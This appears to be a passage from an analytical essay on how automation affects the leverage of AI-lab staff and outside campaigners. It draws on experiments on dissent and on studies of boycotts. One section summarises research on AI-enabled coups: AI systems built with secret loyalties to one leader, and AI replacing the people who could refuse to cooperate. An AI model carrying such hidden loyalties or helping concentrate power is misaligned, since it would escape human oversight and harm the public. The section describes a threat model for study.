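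Now suppose that AI systems do half the work and would carry on without the people who resign. Each departure then costs half as much, or $1 million, and the expected loss falls to $100 million. The laboratory keeps the contract, and would drop it only if more than 300 people threatened to leave. The result is the same if the laboratory first cuts its staff to 250 and 40 per cent of them, as before, threaten to leave. Each of these 100 people does as much work as before automation, so each departure costs $2 million and L is again $200 million.

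But the AI systems may not be able to carry on alone. If each researcher directs a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) and the agents' work stalls or goes wrong when she leaves, her departure might cost $3 million.

| Illustrative case | Loss per departure | L for 200 departures | p × L, with p = 0.5 | Decision when C = $150m | Departures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
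| People do all the work | $2m | $400m | $200m | Concede | More than 150 |
| AI does half and can continue alone | $1m | $200m | $100m | Refuse | More than 300 |
| AI does half but needs the researchers to direct it | $3m | $600m | $300m | Concede | More than 100 |

So whether staff have gained or lost leverage depends both on how much of the work AI does and on what happens to that work when staff leave.

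Automation could lower p as well. If competing laboratories also need fewer people, a researcher who resigns will find it harder to get a comparable job. With p at 0.2, the expected loss in the last row of the table drops to $120 million, and the laboratory refuses even though each departure would hurt it more than before. The calculation also uses the same cost for every departure, which is unrealistic. Twenty people who jointly run one critical system could do more damage by leaving together than a hundred spread across the company.

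### The argument that leverage is about to shrink

Lovely, a journalist, argued in May 2026 that researchers at leading AI companies are unusually powerful but won't stay so. He called them an irreplaceable part of an enormously valuable process, and pointed to pay packages worth as much as a billion dollars. But they are building systems that could do their own jobs. "Should you succeed, your leverage goes away first, then ours," he wrote. UK staff at Google DeepMind had just voted to unionise.

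The first half of this claim has some support. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites Haydn Belfield's finding that AI workers' activism benefited from their shared culture and from the bargaining power that high demand for their skills and limited supply gave them. Still, a billion-dollar offer shows how scarce a handful of people are, and most of their colleagues are easier to replace. Researchers may also have leverage but rarely use it, and Lovely himself thought that open letters and protests had stopped working at the large technology companies.

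*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument well beyond laboratories. It points out that anyone who seized a state in the past needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group, possibly including the head of an AI company, might manage without them. The paper's particular concerns are AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties that insiders could hide in a system, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models.

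Hume's emperor would not have to win over a guard of machines. In the regime-change game, automation raises the leader's strength, θ. If θ exceeds 1, the leader survives even if everyone attacks.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming that anyone plots to take power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they rely on people to work, buy, create, pay taxes and fight. If AI gradually takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to human wishes. The effects can also spread, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence laws.

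Both papers discuss systems that do not yet exist, and neither measures how much power any actual leader has gained. The coup argument also has a weak point in its timing, because a leader needs people to build the obedient systems, and some of those people could refuse or tell others before the systems work. This supports Lovely's view that staff have more influence before full automation than after it.

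### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an estimate of the share of its research and development that AI carries out. The company rated tasks from AL0 to AL5 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it works with no human involved.

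Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at the "leads" level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Work at this level still has a human supervisor by definition. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, these figures come from a prototype index based on internal records such as messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

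OpenAI used different measures. On 6 September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

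eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The two differ because an agent can run for eight hours and produce little, and several can run at once for the same person. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

These figures are the companies' own, and both companies have reasons to appear advanced. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, provided a partial check by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps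 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called that estimate uncertain.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he put the speed-up in the test scores at only about 1.4 times. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers this a fair point about the scores but notes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence.

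Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating on average in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates may be unreliable. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. If the employees are right, something else must be holding the company back, since its models are improving only about twice as fast.

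On 10 November Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The company meets this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

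### Where the work still needs people

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people still make the most consequential decisions. OpenAI's staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. METR concluded that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

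Demand for some kinds of help from colleagues has already fallen. Several OpenAI teams have seen attendance drop at their office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one has stopped holding them. Staff who provide this support may have lost leverage while senior researchers kept theirs. If researchers take more of their questions to agents instead of colleagues, they may also learn less about what those colleagues think.

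The people who remain can become more important as AI does more, because their work increasingly limits how fast the whole job gets done. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share s of a job becomes k times faster and the rest does not, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. If AI does half of a research project ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster, and the half that people do takes up 91 per cent of the new total time. Human review became the constraint at Anthropic when Claude began writing most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

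A strike by the reviewers could therefore do a lot of damage, at least until AI can review code well enough. But there may not be many reviewers. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Olson would expect 100 people to organise more easily than 10,000. However, a chief executive can choose 100 people for their loyalty and afford to pay each of them very highly, and the 9,900 people the company no longer needed would have no work to withhold.

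A leader who needs fewer staff still needs customers, suppliers and governments. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, so dependence on suppliers may even grow. Chip makers and the investors who pay for the chips could then gain some of the leverage that researchers lose, but they may use it to secure payment rather than to support a researcher's objection to a weapon. Customers will matter as long as they have money to spend, although Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will eventually erode wages.

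Governments can restrain a company whether or not it needs its staff. Reis doubts they will do enough, because a state that sees AI companies as a source of national power has reason to rely on them instead. Some proposed rules would also preserve part of the staff's role. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Older models could continue the research in the meantime, so such a law would slow the loss of staff leverage without preventing it.

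## Experiments on dissent, tipping points and protected reporting

Staff with leverage over a chief executive still have to decide to use it. In a real dispute, it is hard to tell whether people joined because others had or because they had all read the same bad news. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers control who sees an ally, receives information or gets a safe way to complain.

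### One ally

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one student at a time among other young men and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he reported that the 123 students went along with the majority in 36.8 per cent of those rounds, although people judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, students made only a quarter as many errors.

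Students became more independent even when the ally's answer was further from the truth than the majority's. In another version, the ally joined the majority after six rounds, and the students' errors jumped back to about the level Asch saw when they had no ally. A company that persuades a known critic to recant may therefore silence some of the people who had agreed with her.

Stanley Milgram tested disobedience to an authority in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965). An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room electric shocks of up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. When participants faced the experimenter alone, 26 out of 40 continued to the end. In a variation, two actors posing as fellow participants shared the task. One refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 out of 40 real participants continued to the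 end.

Neither Asch nor Milgram could punish participants after the experiment. Asch's students disagreed with strangers about the lengths of lines, and Milgram's participants could walk out without losing a salary. The results suggest that seeing someone else refuse makes refusal much easier, but they don't show how many people would refuse if they would lose their jobs for it.

### A committed minority of 25 per cent

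In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the players at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. Players gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not.

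Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates, whom the players could not identify, then all began typing a different name and kept using it. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent were. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate.

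The new name pays better only if more than half of a player's partners use it, but a quarter is enough because people judge from a small sample. In the researchers' model, each player uses the name that was most common in roughly the last 12 encounters, and this rule correctly predicted 80 per cent of choices. If a quarter of all partners use the new name, a player has about a 1.4 per cent chance of having met it in at least seven of the last 12 encounters. If only 15 per cent use it, the chance is about 0.07 per cent, or 20 times smaller. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, and with a large enough minority, players switch faster than they revert.

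The tipping point depends on the setting, and Centola and colleagues did not expect it to be 25 per cent everywhere. According to the paper's supplementary materials, the tipping point in their model is about 40 per cent if players remember their last 100 encounters. It is less than 10 per cent if players value a match on the new name twice as much as a match on the old one.

A workplace differs from this game in more important ways. The game penalised players who failed to match, but only by 10 cents, and nobody's total could fall below zero. No player had a reason to prefer the old name or any power to punish people for using the new one. Once enough others had switched, each player gained by switching too, whereas a strike can still harm each striker however many join. Research Live's *Tip the balance* quotes Centola as saying that a few more people joining the cause could eliminate sexism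 from office culture. His experiment offers little support for that, since people who benefit from a sexist culture have a reason to defend it. The result probably applies better to habits that few people care to defend, such as a team answering emails at night.

### Saudi Arabia: learning what others approve of

Employees who misjudge their colleagues' views may change their behaviour once they learn the truth. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, for sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29.

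In an anonymous survey of married men, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed, although the researchers paid for accurate guesses. The researchers told a random half the true number. At the end, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had been told the number, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. The increase came from men who had underestimated support.

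The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later. About 16 per cent of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. About 6 per cent of wives in the informed group had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent in the other. More wives in the informed group also had such jobs, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

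In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between a day of telephone interviewing from home and similar work in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It told a random subset of them that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The information raised the share choosing the mall job from 18 to 33 per cent, and the share who turned up to do it from 15 to 26 per cent.

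The results on applications and interviews rely on husbands' reports by telephone, but the company's records confirm the effect on attendance. Misperceptions were large among men who rarely discussed the subject and very small among those who discussed it often. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, found largely the same underestimation among both men and women. The patterns were markedly different for its questions about how women's work affects the family, so people can be wrong about their neighbours' views on one question and much less wrong on a closely related one.

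### Hong Kong: learning what others will do

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, ran a similar experiment on a protest and found the opposite effect. A week before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other participants in the study they thought did. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17 per cent. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The analysis covers 1,234 students.

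| Student's earlier guess | Learned the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

When they learned the truth, students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of turnout in the study by about 4.5 percentage points and became less likely to march. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points and became more likely to march. Overall, each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of going by about half a point.

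The numbers of marchers in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages. Only 37 students marched, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. If four more students in the third row had marched, the estimated effect for those who had guessed too high would be less than half as large. The evidence for the fall in the first two rows is weaker than the evidence for the rise in the last two, because the fall is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Students themselves reported whether they had marched. A separate test, which let students express sensitive views without revealing them individually, suggested that they would answer such a question honestly.

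Cantoni and colleagues suggested three reasons why a larger expected turnout might put people off, with some evidence for each. First, a student may leave protesting to others if she expects enough of them to go, and the more public-spirited students were more likely to march. Second, students thought that a larger protest was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Third, marching in a small crowd is a stronger sign of commitment. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had more radical friends than other marchers did.

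### Why both results can be right

The men in Riyadh learned what their neighbours approved of, while the students in Hong Kong learned what their classmates planned to do. A man whose wife takes a job gains from her income whatever other families decide, so he cannot free-ride on them, and learning that his neighbours approve reduces the embarrassment he expects. A Hong Kong student would benefit from more democracy whether or not she had marched for it, so hearing that many others are going gives her less reason to give up her day, unless a large turnout also makes marching safer or more rewarding.

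Expecting others to act can make a person more or less likely to join them. In Lohmann's example, any three of ten people can overturn a regime. If one of them expects each of the other nine to act with probability q, her chance of being the decisive third is 36q²(1 − q)⁷. That chance is about 6 per cent when q is 5 per cent, peaks at 31 per cent when q is about 22 per cent, and falls to 7 per cent when q is 50 per cent. Learning that others are more willing to act than she thought therefore encourages her if she had expected very few to act, but discourages her if she had already expected many.

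Hong Kong's march took place every year, and the authorities largely tolerated it at the time, so a student who stayed home could go the next year. Cantoni and colleagues expect higher turnout to attract people instead when a single confrontation will either bring down a dictator or end with the movement crushed. Granovetter's threshold model assumes that more participants always bring in others, and the Hong Kong result is good evidence that this assumption fails in some protests.

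Attending one protest can also make people more likely to attend later ones. In another Hong Kong experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) used an indirect incentive to get some students to attend a protest. Those students were more likely to attend a protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. So news that puts some people off one march need not stop a movement from growing over several years.

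### Asking workers what they think

Employers can also make it easier for workers to complain. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022) tested this in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* at Shahi Exports, India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes. In May 2016 they asked workers in 12 factory units how large a pay rise they expected. On average, workers expected a rise of about $23 a month and got about $6. The researchers then chose about half of the workers at random for a confidential survey about their jobs, wages and supervisors. Interviewers told these workers that the company wanted to know how satisfied they were. The analysis covers 916 people chosen for the survey and 955 who were not.

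Over the following five months, workers chosen for the survey were about 20 per cent less likely to quit at any given time. The researchers estimate that to keep as many people by raising pay, Shahi would have had to add $30 a month to an average of about $104. The effect came mainly from the quarter of workers most disappointed by the pay rise, who also missed fewer days. The survey made no detectable difference for workers whose expectations the rise had met.

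Management did not see even a summary of the answers until the study period was over, so workers cannot have stayed because it acted on their answers. They may have valued being asked, or hoped for improvements later. In Hirschman's terms, the company gave workers a voice and reduced exit without making a concession. The survey cost about $3,500, including lost output, and saved about $7,200 in recruitment and training.

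The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and the average effect on quitting is smaller and no longer statistically significant when they leave out workers' individual characteristics, particularly length of service. A follow-up trial, reported in *Sotto Voce* (Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, 2021), adds some support. It gave workers an anonymous way to contact their employer by mobile phone. Only 5 per cent said they had used it, yet quitting was 10 per cent lower and absence 5 per cent lower than among workers without it. Neither result shows how long people stay if they speak up repeatedly and nothing changes.

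### Complaints that a worker can deny

Workers may stay silent about a supervisor even in a confidential survey, because they fear their answers will leak. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a way to protect them at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The method, called hard garbling, automatically records a random share of "no" answers as "yes". A worker who complains can then plausibly claim the system created the complaint.

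Suppose that 1,000 workers answer, 50 of them report harassment, and each "no" has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a "yes". About 190 of the 950 "no" answers change, so the company's records contain about 240 complaints. Anyone who obtains the records learns only that each worker recorded as complaining has about a 21 per cent chance of having done so. But the company can still estimate the share of workers who really complained, which is (y − g)/(1 − g), where y is the recorded share of complaints and g is the chance that a "no" changes. Here that is (0.24 − 0.20)/0.80, or 5 per cent.

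J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* describes a telephone survey that randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups and asked them about their direct supervisors. The table below shows how garbling affected the share of workers who reported each kind of behaviour. The third column is calculated from the other two.

| Behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Reported with garbling | Increase |
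|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | about 14% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 6% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 7% | 271% |

Two other measures did much less, and neither significantly increased reporting overall. Interviewers spent time building rapport with some workers, and for others the survey left out which team they belonged to. Leaving out the team also prevents the company from seeing where the problems are. Using the team data, Boudreau and colleagues found that a minority of managers could not account for the harassment, and that often a victim was the only one in their team. An information escrow that waits for a second complaint would leave many of those victims' reports sealed.

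The researchers had no independent record of what supervisors had done, so they could not check individual reports. The experiment also measured only reporting, and a company that learns how common harassment is may still do nothing about it.

### A firm of a few thousand specialists

None of these experiments studied highly paid technology workers. A laboratory's researchers can usually find another job more easily than a garment worker can, but they may stand to lose far more money in unvested shares. They also talk constantly on internal chat. The Saudi results suggest that they will judge their colleagues' views fairly well on subjects they discuss openly but badly on subjects they avoid, which might include whether they would resign over a contract.

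Asch's result is the easiest to apply because it needs only a meeting. An engineer who plans to object can ask one colleague beforehand to speak as well. Centola's result is harder to apply. In a firm of 3,000, 750 committed people may not persuade the rest, particularly if the chief executive strongly prefers the existing policy.

The wording of an appeal may matter a good deal. Announcing that two-thirds of staff oppose a contract reduces each person's fear of standing out, as in Riyadh. But if organisers say that 2,000 people have already signed a letter, the next person may decide that her name isn't needed, as in Hong Kong. If they will publish the letter only once it has a fixed number of signatures, people have a reason to sign until it reaches that number.

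The survey in India was worth nearly 30 per cent of salary to garment workers, who had few other ways to complain. Researchers who already have a staff survey and frequent meetings with executives may care more about what happened after the last complaint. The Indian result therefore doesn't establish that a survey is a cheap way for managers to keep discontented researchers.

Garbling should work for counting complaints across a whole firm. With 3,000 people, a 20 per cent chance of changing each "no" to "yes" and a true complaint rate of 5 per cent, the company's estimate would usually fall within two percentage points of the truth. Garbling works badly for a single small team. If nobody in a team of eight has complained, the records still have about an even chance of showing two or more complaints. To act against one manager, the company would need people willing to give evidence under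 their own names.

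## What boycotts, protests and bad press do to companies

Campaigners outside a company cannot withhold labour from it and may never have bought its products. Their influence depends on whether customers, investors and journalists take an interest. When Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, it pressured the company directly instead of asking governments for a ban. Coca-Cola announced that it would eliminate HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003).

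### Private politics

Economists call campaigns like this private politics, a term Baron (2003) used in *Private Politics* for conflicts that people try to settle without relying on the law or government. Baron and Diermeier observe in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* that many activists turned to private politics because they had concluded that opponents could too easily block them in legislatures, agencies and courts.

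Baron and Diermeier model a campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the company agrees and a threat of harm if it refuses. In the earlier condition for conceding, p × L > C, L is the threatened harm and the reward reduces C. The reward may be only an end to the campaign, which is worth little if the company expects the same people to return with another demand or if nobody can call the campaign off.

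Campaigners often choose companies with good reputations. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that firms with a reputable, socially responsible image were more vulnerable to boycotts. They argue that misconduct is more noticeable at such firms, and that a well-regarded target brings more attention to the cause.

*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) describes a boycott of StarKist tuna, a Heinz brand, over fishing that killed dolphins. Heinz wanted to be seen as health-conscious and caring, but the executive director of the Earth Island Institute, which ran the campaign, wanted people to associate the company with slaughtering dolphins. He did not pretend that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue.

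### What protests do to share prices

To measure what a protest costs shareholders, researchers estimate what the shares would have earned without it. They work out how closely a company's shares followed the market over an earlier period, often about 239 days, and use this to predict the return on each day around the protest. The differences between actual and predicted returns add up to the cumulative abnormal return.

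Between 1962 and 1990, the New York Times reported 342 protests against listed US companies with usable share-price data. The companies' average abnormal return was −1.03 per cent over the 26 days from 20 days before the protest to five days after it. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of about $100 million. The average loss shrinks to 0.40 per cent across the 274 protests that did not coincide with other company news, such as a merger or a profit announcement. Returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 9 percentage points, so a chief executive looking at one company's share price could seldom tell whether a protest had affected it.

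The subject of the protest mattered most. Abnormal returns were about 4 percentage points lower when protesters raised labour issues and 5.5 points lower when they raised consumer issues, perhaps because investors feared losing the cooperation of workers or customers. Each extra paragraph in the New York Times was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. Companies that the newspaper had often covered in the previous year lost less, possibly because investors already knew their faults.

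Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a statistically detectable difference. These data are a poor test of Lohmann's theory of turnout, because they don't measure what observers expected and the average protest had only about 90 participants.

The management scholar Brayden King studied 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after the announcement and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). But newspapers probably give more space to more damaging accusations, so some of the fall may be due to the accusation rather than the coverage.

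### Which boycotts win concessions

About a quarter of the boycotts in that study won a concession. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that the best predictor of success was media attention, ahead of the number of people who sign a petition or consumers who take part. Many boycotts barely affect sales. King said, for instance, that animal-rights activists who boycott the fried-chicken chain KFC will not have much effect on its revenue. Scholars had generally thought that such tactics work by disrupting a target's resources and routines (King 2011), which does not easily explain boycotts with so little effect on sales.

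*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received more press coverage and when their reputation had already fallen. Coverage reaches investors, recruits and business partners as well as shoppers. It also appears within days, while a fall in sales may take months to appear and could have many causes. A company whose reputation is already falling has less goodwill to protect it from the next accusation, and its directors may more readily believe that things could get worse.

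Boycotts against highly admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts against companies outside Fortune magazine's ranking of admired firms, the Kellogg School reports. King advised admired companies to concede early, before the coverage builds, though that may invite further demands.

Sales do sometimes fall after protests and boycotts. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) cites a 4.7 per cent drop after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that the clothing company Fruit of the Loom lost during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Soule chose these examples to argue that protest works, so they show that large losses can happen, but not how often.

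Companies can also respond without conceding. McDonnell and King counted the press releases in which 221 boycott targets publicised good works such as disaster relief, support for the arts or environmental programmes. On average, a company issued 2.4 of these in the six months before a boycott and 3.4 in the six months after. The number of other press releases did not increase. None of the releases issued after a boycott mentioned it, which suggests that the companies wanted to distract readers from the accusations without drawing attention to them.

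To check whether this was part of a general trend towards advertising good works, McDonnell and King also compared the targets with companies of similar size and reputation that nobody had boycotted. They concluded that boycotts significantly increase such publicity. The increase was larger when the boycott received more coverage and when the company already publicised its good works often. But admired companies with a long record of such publicity reacted less, perhaps because their managers felt safe.

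The extra press releases constrain the company only very slightly. There is also evidence of a larger effect. After being boycotted, companies have contributed less to election campaigns, and politicians have returned a larger share of those contributions.

### The cases that researchers do not see

All these studies depend on newspapers, which do not report most protests. In six sample years between 1964 and 1988, the Wall Street Journal covered only 6 per cent of the anti-company protests that the New York Times reported, and the Washington Post covered less than 10 per cent. The studies therefore miss campaigns that no newspaper mentioned, which are probably less likely to succeed.

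Leaving out unreported boycotts could make boycotts seem much more successful than they are. Suppose that campaigners start 1,000 boycotts and newspapers report 133 of them. If a quarter of the reported boycotts and 2 per cent of the others win a concession, the overall success rate is about 5 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, because nobody has a list of the boycotts that went unnoticed. Some successes are missing too, because a company that gives way as soon as campaigners write to it never faces a public boycott.

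Campaigners also choose their targets, and in the data from 1962 to 1990 they tended to protest against large companies with weak cash flow. Shares in these companies might have done badly even without protests, and their managers might have been more willing to give in. Adjusting for each company's likelihood of being targeted barely changed the estimated effects of protest, but the adjustment used only recorded characteristics, such as assets and earlier protests. It could not account for unrecorded information, such as campaigners having heard that a chief executive was already wavering.

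### Tesla and the cost of a chief executive's politics

Elon Musk's politics provoked a consumer backlash against Tesla that researchers could measure in car registrations. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in US counties from March 2020 to April 2025. It compares counties with different shares of Democratic voters before and after October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

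Before October 2022, people in Democratic counties were already taking up Teslas faster than those in Republican ones, probably because of environmental concerns, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers' trend method assumes that, without Musk's politics, this difference would have kept growing at a steady rate. The table shows how the gap between a hypothetical all-Democratic county and an all-Republican one changed each month, in new cars registered per 10,000 vehicles.

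| Type of car | Monthly change in the gap before October 2022 | Monthly change afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +0.147 | −0.048 | −0.195 |
| Other electric and hybrid cars | +0.171 | +0.361 | +0.191 |

By April 2025, 30 months later, the monthly shortfall had grown to about 5.9 Teslas per 10,000 vehicles (30 × 0.195) in the wholly Democratic county and about 3.5 in a county where 60 per cent voted Democratic. Other electric and hybrid cars gained almost exactly what Tesla lost, which suggests that buyers who rejected Tesla mostly chose one of these instead.

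The researchers also used a different method, which compares Tesla with the other cars instead of using the straight line. They subtracted the other cars' sales from Tesla's in each county, which largely cancels out a growing taste for electric cars among Democrats. If every lost Tesla sale goes to a competitor, each one lowers the difference by two cars, so they halved the result.

Between October 2022 and April 2025, Tesla lost an estimated 1.02 million US sales by the trend method, or about 1.26 million by comparison with other cars. That is 67 to 83 per cent of what it actually sold. The losses grew over time, and by the first quarter of 2025 they were about one and a half times Tesla's actual monthly sales.

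Industry analysts doubted a Yale study's estimates of the sales Tesla lost because of Elon Musk's politics, Axios reported in *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The estimates imply that Tesla would otherwise have averaged more than a million US sales a year, but its best year there was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced the additional cars.

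The size of the estimate is open to doubt. The trend method assumes that rapid growth in Democratic counties would have continued for another two and a half years, although many of the keenest buyers there already owned a Tesla. The comparison with other cars accounts for changes in overall demand for electric cars, but not for Democrats tiring of Tesla's ageing models sooner than Republicans did. Both methods also assume that Musk's politics did not affect Republican buyers. The researchers tested this assumption with survey answers and found that dropping it would change the total by only 5 to 8 per cent.

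The direction of the effect is much harder to dispute. The trend in Democratic counties reversed soon after the Twitter purchase, and only for Tesla. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28 per cent in August 2021 to 92 per cent in March 2025. The study was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

It is less clear whether the lost sales constrained Musk. In early 2025, Tesla investors pleaded with him to spend less time running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting programme, according to Fortune (2025). He left at the end of May, but his temporary post allowed only 130 days of government work a year, so he might have left then anyway.

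In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay package for Musk with more than 75 per cent of votes in favour. It was worth up to about $1 trillion if Tesla met extremely ambitious targets. Many investors valued Tesla for the driverless cars and robots he had promised, and they could easily have believed both that his politics had reduced sales and that Tesla would be worth less without him. In Emerson's terms, they depended on Musk more than he depended on any of them.

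### Bud Light

In April 2023 the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted Bud Light, then the best-selling beer in the United States, in an online video. Conservative consumers began to boycott the beer. Within weeks, its retail sales were about a quarter lower than a year earlier, and by early summer Modelo Especial had overtaken it. US revenue at the brewer, Anheuser-Busch InBev, fell by 10.5 per cent in the second quarter and 13.5 per cent in the third.

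Boycotts often fade once news coverage does, but a year after the Bud Light boycott began, the brand had still not recovered most of its lost sales. Switching was easy because shops sold similar beers at similar prices on the same shelf. People also drink beer in front of friends, so even drinkers who did not care about the promotion might have avoided Bud Light to avoid comments. After a few months, many former customers had presumably got used to another brand.

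Bud Light's owner put two marketing executives on leave, but no organisation ran the boycott, so nobody could agree to end it in return for a concession. King found that large, well-organised groups are the most likely to run a successful boycott. The Bud Light case shows that an unorganised boycott can also do great damage, but a company has little reason to concede when it has nobody to negotiate with.

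### QuitGPT

The campaign against ChatGPT began in early February 2026, soon after public records showed that Greg and Anna Brockman had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. *QuitGPT is going viral* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a decentralised campaign that spread through Reddit, Instagram and its own websites. Campaigners asked people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and use a competing chatbot.

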